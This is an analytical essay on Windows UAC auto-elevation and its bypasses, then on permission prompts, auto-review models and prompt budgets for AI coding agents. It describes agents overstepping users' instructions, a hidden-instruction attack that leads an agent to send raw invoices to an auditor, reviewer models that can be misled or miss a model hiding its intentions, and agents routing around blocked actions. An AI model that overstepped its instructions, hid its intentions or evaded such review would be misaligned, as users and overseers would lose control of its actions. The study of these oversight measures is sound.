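DeVaan's post was online by 4 February. Late the next day, he and Steven Sinofsky, the senior vice president in charge of Windows engineering, announced two changes, according to The Register's *High-slider integrity planned for Windows 7 UAC*. The page with the slider would run with administrator rights, so programs with standard rights could no longer operate it. Windows would also prompt for approval whenever anyone changed the UAC setting.

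The Register reported that Microsoft had been working on the changes before the dispute. In Microsoft's post, the two men said this only about the first change, which they called a bug fix. They made the second change in response to the feedback.

DeVaan and Sinofsky compared the setting to a password. People who are already logged on still have to enter their old password to choose a new one, because the change affects every later check. They acknowledged that the exception was inconsistent with the rest of the new default. They also quoted a reader who asked whether Microsoft should give people a false sense of security or strengthen the real boundaries, and warned users not to expect protection that did not exist.

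They kept their general position, writing that if the first step of an attack was to get code running on the machine, "nothing after that is material". Taken literally, this would mean that standard rights give no protection against malware, since those rights only limit programs that are already running. Yet DeVaan had written that running with standard rights was the most effective way to secure a system against malware.

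The critics had the better argument about the slider. The extra prompt would rarely appear, and it protected all the others. But a program that gained administrator rights, for example through auto-elevation, could still change the setting without using the slider.

### Trusted programs acting for untrusted ones

Before auto-elevating a program, Windows checks its signature and folder, but these do not show whether the user or other software started the request. A trusted Windows program running with standard rights shares an account with the user's other programs, which can interfere with it. Critics argued that malware could therefore make a trusted program request elevation, which Windows would grant without a prompt. Security researchers call this general weakness the confused deputy problem.

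Russinovich conceded the point in his 2009 article. He thought honest software companies would not exploit the weakness, because that took deliberate effort and fixing their programs was easier. Malware authors could exploit it, but he replied that malware could also take over an elevation the user had approved, or trigger a convincing request for one. He concluded that, against malware, the new default was "no more or less secure" than "Always notify". Malware written on the assumption that it would have administrator rights would fail under both.

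This is largely right for a patient attacker. Most Vista users probably saw at least one prompt a week, so malware that waited for a genuine prompt would soon get one, and the user would have good reason to approve it.

But one setting can be harder to break than another even if malware can get past both. Malware that has to wait may be caught in the meantime, for example after an antivirus update. If malware triggers a prompt, users may refuse it. In the British Columbia study, 14 of 36 people did not approve a fake prompt unrelated to their task. At that rate, malware that made one unexpected request on each of 1,000 computers would fail to get administrator rights on about 390. If it could use auto-elevation instead, no user would have the chance to refuse.

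The study was small, and malware that kept prompting the user would eventually succeed on many of the 390 computers. Still, silent elevation is faster and more reliable, and the user sees nothing suspicious. Russinovich's claim therefore holds for malware that can defeat both settings or neither, but not for much of the malware that can defeat only one.

How much this mattered depends on the computer. Malware can steal or delete the user's own data without administrator rights, so on a home computer with one account, those rights may let it do little more harm, although malware that can turn off the security software is harder to find and remove. On a shared computer, administrator rights also put other people's files at risk.

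### What attackers did later

Later evidence mostly supports the critics. Eleven Forum's *Evolving the Windows 11 User Model* reproduces a retrospective by MORSE, a Microsoft team that reviews the security of Windows features. MORSE concluded that auto-elevation and the new slider positions had greatly increased the number of ways around UAC and eroded Vista's security gains. It did not make this criticism of Microsoft's third way of reducing prompts, which was to redesign the tasks that caused many of them.

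The retrospective cited a public collection of 79 ways around UAC that each worked on at least one version of Windows from Windows 7 onwards. It also cited data from MITRE, a non-profit that catalogues attackers' methods, showing that at least eight groups had bypassed UAC in real attacks and that more than 40 variants of malware included ways to do so.

The figure of 79 is a count of methods, not of infected computers, and MORSE did not report how many of the methods depended on auto-elevation. Microsoft's policy of not committing to fix ways around UAC probably made the problem worse, because attackers could keep using publicly known methods. MORSE was introducing a replacement for UAC, so it had a reason to emphasise UAC's weaknesses.

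The malware that avoided the prompts is harder to dismiss as evidence. Its writers would have had little reason to avoid a prompt that was no obstacle, so their effort suggests that the prompts stopped some attacks, or at least made some users suspicious.

Microsoft may still have been right to change Vista's default. If Windows 7 had prompted as often as Vista, more people might have turned UAC off completely. Every program they opened would then have had full rights, including malware too crude to exploit auto-elevation. Neither Microsoft nor its critics measured how many people would have turned UAC off, so it is uncertain which default would have led to fewer infections overall.

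### A separate account for administration

Microsoft announced a stricter arrangement in November 2024. Holdsworth (2024), in *Administrator protection on Windows 11*, described a mode in which people have only standard rights when they sign in. It works as follows:

1. A program requests administrator rights, and Windows asks the user to authorise it. By default, the user has to confirm their identity, normally through Windows Hello, which recognises a face or fingerprint or accepts a PIN.
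2. Windows creates an administrator token from a hidden account linked to the user's own and gives it to the program.
3. When the program ends, Windows destroys the token. The next program that needs administrator rights requires a new approval.

A reader asked how this differed from UAC, which also gave administrator rights only to the programs that needed them. Nilanjana Ganguly of Microsoft replied that Windows now discarded the administrator token as soon as the task finished. This changes little for the approved program, since a UAC approval also lasted only until the process ended. But Windows no longer creates a full administrator token when the user logs on.

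The separate account is a bigger change. An elevated program now uses the hidden account's settings instead of the shared ones that malware could alter under UAC. This resembles the arrangement Johansson ranked above consent prompts in Vista's time, except that Windows creates and manages the second account.

It also brings back the compatibility problems the Vista team had wanted to avoid. Microsoft's *Enhance your application security with administrator protection* (2025) warned developers that documents saved by an elevated program would go to the hidden account's folders by default. A person who chose a dark theme in Notepad would not see it when running Notepad with administrator rights. Microsoft did not support running its own programming tool, Visual Studio, elevated in this mode.

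Microsoft also had to remove auto-elevation, because a separate account gives little protection if malware can make a trusted program use it without the user knowing. *Evolving the Windows User Model* (spoofy, 2025), written for MORSE, called auto-elevation "a huge hole in the Windows security model". After the removal, 23 programs and about 92 components could no longer elevate silently. A few start-up entries still can, but only an administrator can change them.

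The new prompts therefore result partly from separating the accounts. They are not evidence that Microsoft now expects people to read every dialog. The separate settings protect an elevated program from some kinds of interference even if the user approved it without thinking.

MORSE tested the 79 known ways around UAC and found that Administrator protection fully or partly blocked all but one. spoofy did not report how many it blocked fully. The test also favoured Administrator protection, because attackers had developed those methods against the old design. Google Project Zero's *Windows Administrator Protection* describes nine ways a researcher found to gain full administrator rights silently under the new design, all of which Microsoft has since fixed.

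Some old weaknesses remain. An approved program may still load a malicious code library from an unprotected folder, as Russinovich described in 2009. Windows prompts when it creates an administrator token, not each time a program uses one, so malware that obtained an existing token would not trigger a prompt.

Windows Hello gives good evidence that the computer's owner is present, but the owner can still approve the wrong program. It takes more effort than clicking Yes, so it might make some people stop and think, but it could also become just as automatic. Microsoft cites no test of which happens in its announcements.

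### Release, withdrawal and return

Holdsworth wrote that Microsoft aimed to turn the mode on by default "very soon", and Microsoft repeated this in May 2025. It released the mode in an optional update that October and then withdrew it. In a note dated 23 January 2026, Microsoft said it had found a reliability problem and had disabled the mode in both ordinary and test versions of Windows. It did not describe the problem, though two commenters on Holdsworth's announcement had been unable to sign in after turning on an early version.

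In February, Microsoft's *Strengthening Windows trust and security through user transparency and consent* (2026) still listed Administrator protection among the controls on which the company would build further security work. The mode returned to test versions in March but remained off by default, according to Microsoft's *Announcing Windows 11 Insider Preview Build 26300.7965 (Dev Channel)* (2026).

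The second general release began on 27 August with an optional update, described in Microsoft's *August 27, 2026—KB5120998 (OS Builds 26200.9278 and 26100.9278) Preview* (2026). Eleven Forum's *What is new in Windows 11 for August 2026* (2026) reproduces a notice that the September security update would also include the mode, as part of a gradual rollout. The mode was still off by default in version 26H2 when Microsoft updated its guide to that version on 29 September. Two people on the forum where Brink posted instructions reported that an update had turned it on without asking them, but Microsoft's documents don't indicate that this was intended.

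Microsoft also changed its description of how much protection the mode offers. In 2024, Holdsworth called it "a new security boundary" and promised that Microsoft would fix any reported security bugs. In the August 2026 release notes, Microsoft wrote that Administrator protection "is not classified as a formal security boundary".

Microsoft's overview page, updated on the same day, shows the change. It keeps Holdsworth's statement that the separate accounts help prevent malware from compromising elevated programs, but omits the end of the original sentence, "thus making elevation a security boundary".

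The release notes give no reason. One possible reason is that researchers kept finding ways to bypass the mode. STAR Labs' *Windows Administrator Protection* (2026) lists a flaw from June 2026 that let an attacker with ordinary rights on the computer do so without any action by the user. Microsoft rated the flaw "Important" and issued a fix.

That fix came two months before the new wording, so it does not show how Microsoft will treat later flaws. Microsoft can fix flaws in a feature that is not a security boundary, but it has not promised to, and the known ways around UAC accumulated under a similar policy. The separate account makes Administrator protection stronger than UAC, but its lasting value depends partly on whether Microsoft keeps fixing its flaws.

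### What the return to prompting implies for Windows 7

MORSE concluded that auto-elevation had weakened Windows too much, and that the extra security of Administrator protection was worth some inconvenience. The Windows 7 compromise may still have been reasonable in 2009, because Windows and other companies' programs needed administrator rights far more often then, so silent elevation saved users more prompts. spoofy expected users of Administrator protection to see more prompts than before but "many fewer than the Vista days", because Microsoft had since removed many of the reasons for elevation.

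If that is right, the redesign of tasks has made it easier to remove auto-elevation. Microsoft could have withdrawn silent elevation as the number of prompts fell, but it is still the default seventeen years after the release of Windows 7, which introduced it. People who leave Administrator protection off still have auto-elevation and its weaknesses.

Microsoft does not appear to have published prompt counts or approval rates for the new mode. Its announcements and documentation do not give the average number of prompts per session or the share of sessions with more than two, although Fathi and DeVaan published comparable figures for Vista and Windows 7. The claim that there are many fewer prompts than in Vista's time is plausible but unquantified.

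In DeVaan's experiment, the new default made sessions with more than two prompts much rarer, but that result is only a rough guide to the effect of removing auto-elevation today. The effect might be smaller, because fewer tasks now need administrator rights, or larger for people who often change system settings. Confirming one's identity also takes longer than clicking Yes, so people might become irritated after fewer prompts than they did in 2009.

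Reports on Brink's forum suggest that some of the prompts come from utilities that request administrator rights when users sign in, including ones from AMD, Logitech and Intel. Microsoft had faced the same problem in 2006 with a webcam program and its own Messenger updater. Someone with two such utilities would have answered two prompts before starting any work, so a third prompt would take them past DeVaan's threshold.

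These are only a few reports, from people interested enough in the mode to discuss it. These users may also blame the mode for prompts it didn't cause. One user listed two backup programs among those that now needed approval, and another replied that both had always needed it.

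## How do people answer the permission prompts of AI agents?

People approve almost all permission prompts from AI agents. Users of Claude Code, a programming agent, allow 97 percent of its prompts, according to *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) by Anthropic, the AI company that makes it. In the company's experiment with 1,053 paid testers, fewer than one in seven refused a clearly dangerous command. Testers refused it less often after answering many requests, but most of those who saw it early in a session also approved it. Developers have cut the number of requests by confining agents to part of the computer, letting users set standing rules, and having a second AI model judge actions in the user's place.

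### What a request shows

A coding agent works in a loop. An AI model chooses an action, such as editing a file or running a command. The program around the model carries out the action, and the model uses the result to choose the next one. After the user describes a task, the agent may go through hundreds of these steps (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026, *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files*). A permission prompt pauses the loop until the user answers.

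Claude Code's Manual mode asks before most actions that edit files, run shell commands (text instructions to the operating system) or reach the network, according to Anthropic. Simple commands that only read, such as listing a folder, run without a request. Anthropic's documentation shows a typical prompt, in which the agent wants to run a project's tests. It gives a short description, "Run the test suite", and the exact command, "npm test". The user can then:

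- approve the command once
- approve it and stop further requests about commands that start the same way
- approve it and switch to auto mode, in which a second model judges later actions
- refuse, and optionally tell the agent why

If the user chooses the second option for a shell command, Claude Code remembers the choice in all later sessions on that project, but permission to edit files lasts only until the session ends. Users can also write their own rules to allow or forbid particular actions, or start a session in a mode that skips nearly all requests.

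Seeing the exact command gives the user a better idea of what will happen than a UAC prompt did. But a harmless-looking command can still have hidden effects. In an example from Zhong and colleagues, an agent asks to build a project that includes a malicious component. The request shows an ordinary build command, but when it runs, the component reads the user's secret login key.

The user of an AI agent also often has less context than a Vista user did. A UAC prompt usually followed something the person had just done, such as opening an installer. An agent chooses its own commands, so the user has to work out what each one does and whether the task needs it.

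According to OpenAI, its coding agent, Codex, has two separate controls. A sandbox limits which files and network connections the agent's commands can reach, and an approval policy determines when Codex must ask for approval. By default, Codex can edit files and run commands within the project folder without asking, but must ask before going beyond it. Codex can also operate other applications on the user's screen, but requests for access to them go directly to the user, even when a second model reviews other requests.

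The same edit can trigger a permission prompt in one coding agent but not in another. Zhong and colleagues compared the default settings of six agents. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and the VS Code version of Copilot asked before changing files in the project, while Codex, OpenCode and Cursor did not. An agent that asks about every routine edit will tend to have a higher approval rate than one that asks only about unusual actions, even if their users are equally careful.

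Claude Code usually started in manual mode until August 2026. Auto mode has since replaced it as the default, first on individual and team plans and then on the rest, so people who keep the default no longer answer routine permission requests. OpenAI's Codex still sends requests to the user by default.

### How often agents ask

Neither company appears to have published the average number of requests in a session. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026), a paper by OpenAI staff, gives the best available rate. In its illustrative snapshot of 10,000 Codex actions, 720 had to leave the sandbox and would have interrupted the user under manual approval.

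That is about one action in 14. At that rate, the third request would come after about 42 actions on average. People in Microsoft's experiment became irritated after two prompts, and a session with hundreds of actions would produce far more than that. Claude Code's Manual mode probably prompts more often, because it also requires approval for edits inside the project. Anthropic says its prompts present developers with dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day.

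Counts per session are also hard to compare with Microsoft's, because an agent session may cover a single task and one person can run several agents at once.

### Approving requests and turning them off

The approval rate in Claude Code appears to have risen from the 93 percent that Anthropic reported earlier in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. Anthropic did not give the period or the number of users for either figure, so the rise might reflect a change in who was using the product. Better models may also have proposed fewer unwanted commands, or people may have become less careful.

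A high approval rate is compatible with careful reading, as it was for UAC. Anthropic reports that users reject 39 percent of the plans Claude Code presents for whole tasks, compared with 3 percent of individual permission requests, so they don't accept everything the agent proposes. But the gap doesn't show how many bad commands people would catch, because rejecting a plan is often just a way to ask for changes, and a plan has many more points to disagree with than a command to run some tests.

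Many users also arrange to see fewer requests. Anthropic reported several measures for June 2026:

- 49.5 percent of active users of the command-line version had written a rule allowing some shell commands without a request.
- 62 percent of users had either bypassed permission checks or chosen "don't ask again" for a shell command.
- 25 percent of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed.

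The second figure combines people who turned off nearly every check with people who only got tired of approving the same test. The third is easier to compare with the 12 percent of consumer Vista sessions that had UAC off, but Claude Code's users are mostly programmers, who may be more willing than Vista's consumers to change such settings and have far more requests to avoid.

Many of the rules were very broad. Anthropic found that 5 percent allowed any shell command, and another 43 percent allowed everything run through an interpreter such as Python, which can do almost anything on the computer. These may be shares of all active users, in which case nearly everyone who wrote a rule wrote a sweeping one, or shares of the rule-writers, in which case about half did. Trębacz and colleagues found similarly broad rules at OpenAI, where a sizable minority allowed every command that began with "python".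 One person had allowed Codex to start another copy of itself with the checks turned off.

People with more experience turn off approval requests more often. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20 percent of sessions, compared with over 40 percent for people who had reached 750 sessions. The data cover users who signed up after 19 September 2025, and the study appeared the following February, so anyone with 750 sessions must have averaged about five a day. Such heavy users may have wanted more automation from the start, so the figures do not prove that individuals doubled their use of automatic approval as they gained experience.

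Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. A turn is the agent's work from a user's instruction until it stops. Anthropic interpreted this as a sign that experienced users were monitoring the work instead of approving each step. Its data on the reasons for interruptions only partly support this interpretation. People interrupted to supply missing technical information or corrections in 32 percent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 percent.

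An interruption can also come too late to prevent harm. In a sample of nearly one million actions by agents on its public API, Anthropic classified 0.8 percent, or about 8,000, as irreversible.

In *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), Salerno, Gao and colleagues asked 107 software practitioners how they handled permission requests. Respondents could choose several answers. About 48 percent said they read requests carefully, 34 percent skimmed them and 21 percent approved by default. A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee complained that having to click something "every 10 seconds" defeated the purpose of using an agent to work faster.

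Most respondents said their attention depended on the risk. About 77 percent said they checked requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges more closely, and 64 percent said the same of unexpected requests. If people do behave this way, a 97 percent approval rate could be harmless, because they would save their attention for the requests that matter. But these answers are self-reported, and the researchers recruited respondents partly through their own contacts and online communities.

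Zhong and colleagues collected 290 public reports of agents misusing files between February 2024 and March 2026, and found that a weakness in user review contributed to 105. Automatic approval played a part in 80 of these and an uninformative request in 31, and some involved both. People rarely file a report when automatic approval goes well, so the counts don't measure how risky it is.

### Requests that people should refuse

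Anthropic's experiment tested whether people notice a dangerous request among ordinary ones. The 1,053 testers worked on coding tasks in an environment built for the study. Partway through each session, the researchers replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which would not run even if approved. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 percent) refused it.

The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session and about 5 percent after 50 or more requests. This comparison comes closer than any UAC experiment to directly testing whether answering more prompts makes people approve more harmful ones. However, Anthropic did not say whether it randomly assigned the number of earlier requests. Testers who reached 50 may have been people who clicked through everything quickly, or they may have been tired after a long session.

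Fatigue within the session explains only a small part of the result. If every tester had done as well as those who saw the command early, about 179 would have caught it, 36 more than did, and more than 80 percent would still have approved it. The testers may have formed the habit of approving prompts in other work, or may not have understood the command.

The testers also knew that they were being evaluated, but they had little to lose, because the code was not their own and the environment existed only for the study. People may be more careful with files they care about. Anthropic published the result when it announced that auto mode would become the default, so it had an interest in showing that manual approval worked badly. Even so, allowing for chance alone, the true refusal rate for testers like these would be between about 12 and 16 percent. The rate in ordinary work would have to be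 several times higher for manual approval to be a reliable safeguard.

A smaller experiment looked at what an approval request should show. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (2026), Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues gave 80 volunteers 12 requests each, half of them unsafe. In one scenario, the user wants the agent to send only summary totals to an auditor. Hidden instructions in a document lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a file. The agent then asks to send that file to the auditor. The recipient and the file name look right, and only the earlier steps reveal the problem.

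The researchers divided the volunteers into four groups of 20 and showed each group a different amount of information.

| What the request showed | Unsafe requests approved | Safe requests approved | Median time per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| Those details, the user's instructions and a log of earlier steps | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
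| The same facts, arranged to show the action's consequences | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Approvals of unsafe requests fell by more than half from the first version to the last, while approvals of safe ones fell only slightly. Most of the improvement came from giving people more facts. Arranging the facts around consequences may have helped a little more, but the difference was small enough to be due to chance.

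The extra information took longer to read. At the median times, someone with 100 requests a day would spend about 27 minutes on the first version and 55 on the last. The volunteers had only 12 requests, half of them unsafe, so they had time and reason to be suspicious. In ordinary work, where nearly every request is harmless, people might soon stop reading the longer version.

People outside the software industry face the same problem when an agent handles their email or travel. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026), 113 US residents from outside the industry supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Seven of the actions went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages.

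One group had to answer a request for each of 18 actions, seven of which went too far. For a second group, an AI model let eight harmless actions through and passed the other ten to the user, including all seven that went too far. The first group approved those seven actions 40 percent of the time, and the second approved them 46 percent of the time. That difference could easily be chance, and 18 requests may be too few to wear people out. Still, the result gives no sign that reducing requests on this scale makes people more careful.

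A third group first chose "allow", "ask" or "never" as their rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. They chose "ask" 81 percent of the time, and then approved 67 percent of the excessive actions they were asked about. Participants who chose "never" for a category got no requests about it, so those who did get requests were probably more permissive. But even counting the actions that their rules blocked, this group stopped only about 40 percent of the excessive actions, compared with 60 percent in the group that decided on each action individually. Yan assigned some later participants only to the third group, so the assignment was not fully random.

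Some participants may have been happy for the assistant to do more than they had asked. In the first group, 88 percent let it call the airport to confirm a flight, which many people would find helpful. Yan's approval rates therefore partly measure what people were willing to accept, whereas approving the command in Anthropic's experiment was clearly a mistake.

### How developers have cut the requests

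A sandbox mostly removes the need to ask, as Windows 7 did when it redesigned tasks for standard users. If a command cannot change anything outside the project folder or connect to the internet, there is less need for a person to approve it. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) introduced sandboxing in Claude Code, which reduced permission prompts by 84 percent in Anthropic's internal use. In OpenAI's snapshot, 9,280 of the 10,000 actions stayed inside the Codex sandbox and needed no approval.

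The agent can still delete or damage files inside the sandbox. Sandboxes also block legitimate work, such as tests that need a file elsewhere on the computer. The product may then ask to run the command outside the sandbox, and Zhong and colleagues found that repeated requests of this kind led people to turn the sandbox off.

Standing rules can spare users repeated prompts, but rules that are too broad also remove a useful check. Someone who has approved running a project's tests gains little from approving them again ten minutes later, although the agent may have changed the tests in between. A rule that allows every Python command lets the agent do almost anything without asking. Claude Code lets users create such exemptions, which Windows 7 did not, but in auto mode it ignores the broadest ones so that they do not bypass the second model's review.

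A single request to approve a plan can also replace a series of requests. After a user accepts a plan in Claude Code, the agent can carry it out in auto mode without asking about each edit. But the user has approved only the plan, and an individual command may depart from it.

In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model, rather than the user, checks the agent's actions. It judges each action against what the user asked for, whereas auto-elevation in Windows 7 relied on where a program came from. The model reads the user's messages and the agent's proposed actions, but Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that they cannot lead the model to a bad decision. When the model blocks an action, the agent usually looks for a safer way to continue. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, Claude Code goes back to asking the user.

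Anthropic tested an early version of auto mode on 10,000 real actions from its employees' sessions, and it wrongly blocked 0.4 percent of the harmless ones. It missed 17 percent of 52 real actions in which an agent had gone further than the user wanted, though with so few cases the true share could be from about 10 to 30 percent. Anthropic acknowledged that auto mode was arguably a step backwards for someone who reviews every action carefully. In the later experiment with paid testers, auto mode blocked 89 percent of the dangerous commands, including all but six of the 143 that people caught.

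Codex has a similar option, in which a second Codex agent reviews requests to leave the sandbox. OpenAI's *Auto-review* lists the actions the reviewer should block, such as sending passwords to untrusted places or causing serious, irreversible damage. In the snapshot, the reviewer approved 713 of the 720 requests that would otherwise have gone to the user, and refused seven. The main agent found another way to continue after four of the refusals and stopped to ask the user after the other three.

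The reviewer approves 99 percent of requests, more than Claude Code's users do, but as with people, tests with harmful requests are more informative. It refused 90 percent of artificial cases in which an agent overstepped its instructions. Trębacz and colleagues also found ways to mislead it, and warned that it could miss a model hiding its intentions.

Evidence from ordinary use is harder to interpret. In May and June 2026, Anthropic used a model to grade the harm in Claude Code sessions that its safety systems had flagged. The model found serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, comparable to deleting records from a company's live database, in 6.3 percent of flagged sessions with manual approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. Users were not randomly assigned to a mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work. The safety systems may also have flagged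 more harmless sessions in auto mode, which would lower its percentage even if it were no safer.

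## How would a limit on prompts per session work for an AI agent?

A prompt budget is a limit on how many approval requests one person receives in a session or a day. Under this limit, the software that runs an AI agent would save its requests for the actions with the greatest expected harm, and other safeguards would have to cover the rest. The limit improves safety only if people catch a much larger share of bad actions when they get fewer requests. Researchers have hardly measured whether they do. Several designs published in 2026 limit or penalize requests, but their tests used simulated people or simulated losses.

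### The trade-off

When an agent proposes an action, the expected loss is the chance that the action is unwanted multiplied by the loss it would then cause. If an email has a 1 percent chance of going to the wrong client, and that mistake would cost $2,000, the expected loss is $20.

Suppose the software ranks a session's actions by expected loss and asks about the top k. Let S(k) be the total expected loss of those k actions, r(k) the share of unwanted actions the reviewer catches when there are k requests, and c the cost of each request. That cost includes the reviewer's time, the delay to the work, and any harmless actions the reviewer refuses by mistake. The best limit is the k that maximises:

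r(k) × S(k) − c × k

If r(k) stayed the same however many requests there were, another request would be worthwhile whenever it prevented more loss than it cost. If r(k) falls as requests multiply, another request also weakens the reviewer's check on all the others. Going from k requests to k + 1 is then worthwhile only if:

r(k+1) × (expected loss of the next action) > [r(k) − r(k+1)] × S(k) + c

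The left side is the loss prevented on the additional action, and the right side is the protection lost on the first k actions plus the burden of asking.

Suppose an agent proposes 40 risky actions with a total expected loss of $100. Assume for illustration that a reviewer catches 80 percent of the bad actions among five requests, but only 30 percent among 40. Reviewing all 40 would then prevent $30 of the expected loss. Leaving aside the burden of reviewing requests, reviewing only the five riskiest actions would prevent more loss only if those five carry more than $37.50 of the total ($30 ÷ 0.8).

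An agent updating a company's customer records might meet that condition. Thirty-five of its actions change a copy that the company can restore. The other five delete originals or send messages to customers, and they account for $60 of the $100. An agent issuing 40 refunds of similar size would not meet the condition, because any five refunds account for only $12.50. The table adds a cost of 50 cents per request.

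| | Customer records | Refunds |
|---|---|---|
| Loss prevented with 5 requests | $48.00 | $10.00 |
| Loss prevented with 40 requests | $30.00 | $30.00 |
| Net benefit of 5 requests | $45.50 | $7.50 |
| Net benefit of 40 requests | $10.00 | $10.00 |

Comparing only two limits can miss a better one between them. If r(k) falls in a straight line from 80 to 30 percent, the best limit for the refunds is 23 or 24 requests, with a net benefit of almost $20. For the customer records, five is still the best limit, provided the reviewer does no better with fewer.

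### How fast does attention fall?

Microsoft's UAC data cannot supply r(k). DeVaan reported how many prompts irritated people, not what share of harmful requests they caught.

Anthropic's experiment with a planted dangerous command comes closer. Refusals fell from about 17 percent early in a session to 5 percent after 50 or more requests. At those rates, asking less often would prevent more loss if the remaining requests covered more than about 29 percent of the expected loss. But the experiment measured refusals at particular points in a session, whereas r(k) is an average over all k requests.

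Medicine provides a larger set of measurements. In *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (2017), Ancker, Edwards and colleagues studied 112 primary care clinicians who had received more than 1.2 million computer reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations. For each additional reminder per patient visit, clinicians were 30 percent less likely to accept any given one. They also accepted fewer when more of the reminders were repeats about the same patient. The number of patients they saw in a year made no clear difference, and their response to newly introduced reminders did not decline over time.

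If a reviewer's catch rate fell by 30 percent with each extra request, and all the actions were equally risky, the best limit would be three, ignoring any other drawbacks of asking. With the straight-line fall assumed for the refunds, it would be 30 or 31. The best limit therefore depends heavily on how the catch rate falls. The medical figure is only a loose guide to that, because the researchers compared different clinicians instead of varying the number of reminders, and a clinician may decline a reminder for a good reason.

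Turan (2026), in *Oversight Has a Capacity*, simulated how fatigue affects a reviewer who approves agents' actions. The reviewer catches every dangerous action up to a set number of requests. After that, the chance of catching one falls by two percentage points with each further request, to a minimum of 20 percent. Turan ran the simulation on 125 actions that an AI model and a set of rules had scored for risk. For a reviewer who tired after 25 requests, the best policy was to request approval for 64 percent of the actions, which let 42 percent of the dangerous ones through. Requesting approval for every action let 57 percent of the dangerous ones through.

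Turan assumed that people tire, so the simulation is not evidence that they do. Even with that assumption, the best policy sent the reviewer 80 requests, far more than five. One reason is that two thirds of the actions needed approval or blocking, whereas most actions in ordinary work are harmless.

Reviewers' accuracy might also rise before it falls. *Fatigue-Aware Learning to Defer via Constrained Optimisation* (Zhang, Rosewarne and colleagues, 2026) draws on psychological research to model experts who improve as they warm up and then tire. In one of its examples, accuracy rises from 90 to 100 percent before falling towards 70. If people reviewing an agent's requests behave like this, a very low limit would stop them before they reach their peak accuracy.

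The curve should also account for people who stop answering requests. According to Zhong and colleagues, some users let agents act without prompts because the alternative is to answer hundreds in a session. These users catch nothing at the approval step. A lower limit could improve on that even if nobody read the prompts more carefully.

Fewer requests don't guarantee good answers either. In Yan's experiment, the participants who had set their own rules saw fewer requests about actions that went too far than the other groups did. But they approved 133 of the 148 such actions that were carried out in their group, and only 15 ran automatically.

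### A test of capped questions

The most direct test of a cap limited questions about what the user wants rather than safety approvals. *Ask Less, Ask Better* (Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues, 2026) tested eight AI models on customer service tasks in four areas, including airline bookings and online shopping. Another model played the customer and revealed preferences only when asked. Some agents could ask unlimited questions, while others could ask at most one, two or three per task, not counting confirmations that the company's rules required.

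The researchers counted each question as one unit of attention, plus up to one more if it was hard to read and up to one more if it was not worth asking. The agents without a limit scored 49.4 out of 100 on the tasks.

| Limit on questions | Reduction in attention cost | Points lost on the tasks | Share of the benefit of asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
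| Three | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

The last column is the most informative because agents completed many tasks without asking anything. Agents limited to one question lost about half of the possible benefit of asking. Telling agents to ask sparingly reduced the demand on users' attention by only 16 percent, so an enforced limit was much more effective.

No single limit suited every model or task. Three models asked especially useful questions and did best with a limit of two or three, while the other five did best with a limit of one. In a separate set of research tasks, where the user held up to 20 clues, limits of one to eight questions reduced the demand on the user's attention by only 16 percent on average and lowered scores by 3.1 points. By the researchers' measure, the drop in scores outweighed the reduced demand on attention.

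Two people also compared pairs of conversations with the same number of questions. In 75 percent of the answers that expressed a preference, they found the conversation with the higher attention cost more tiring. Whether the questions were worth asking mattered more than their length. A limit that counts every request equally therefore doesn't capture the full burden, since a needless request seems to tire people more than a necessary one.

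Simulated customers do not get tired, so the test could not show whether people answer more carefully when they get fewer requests. It measured how much effort a limit saves and how much information it loses. That loss would be more serious for safety approvals, because wrongly deleting a database does more damage than misjudging a shopper's preferences.

### Choosing which actions to ask about

Microsoft has argued that agents should pass only higher-impact or uncertain actions to people, according to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026). With a fixed number of prompts per session, the software must also set a threshold for asking before the agent's later proposals are known. If the threshold is too low, the prompts may run out before the most dangerous action comes up, and if it is too high, some prompts go unused.

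Mathematicians have studied a similar problem, in which an employer with a fixed number of places considers candidates one at a time and must accept or reject each on the spot. *Uniformly Bounded Regret in the Multi-Secretary Problem* (Arlotto and Gurvich, 2017) analyses a rule that adjusts the hiring standard according to the ratio of places left to candidates still to come.

Under a similar rule, an agent allowed five requests over about 200 actions would ask about the riskiest 2.5 percent of them. If it has used only one request after 100 actions, it has four left for the next 100 and can ask about the riskiest 4 percent. If it has used four after only 20 actions, it has one left for the other 180 and should ask only about the riskiest 0.6 percent.

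Arlotto and Gurvich proved that their rule's average shortfall against an employer who could see every candidate in advance stays below a fixed amount, however many candidates there are. If the employer instead sets a standard in advance and never adjusts it for hires already made, the shortfall generally grows with the square root of the number of candidates, because the employer tends to fill the places too early.

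The proof assumes that the employer knows the number of candidates and the distribution of their abilities, and that each candidate's ability is independent of the others'. But an agent's session may end at any time, and its risky actions often occur close together. Developers could estimate the usual pattern from past sessions. *LEASH* (2026) describes a system that sets its threshold this way, choosing the score that a target share of past tasks would exceed. The system met its target only approximately, and it passed tasks to a stronger AI agent rather than a person.

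Another approach is to assign a cost to each request instead of limiting the number of requests. *Act or Escalate?* (2026) says an agent should ask when its estimated chance of being right falls below 1 − 1/R, where R is the cost of a mistake divided by the cost of asking. If a mistake costs $100 and a request costs $1, the agent asks whenever it is less than 99 percent sure. It might then make no requests on a quiet day and 50 on a day when it is often unsure.

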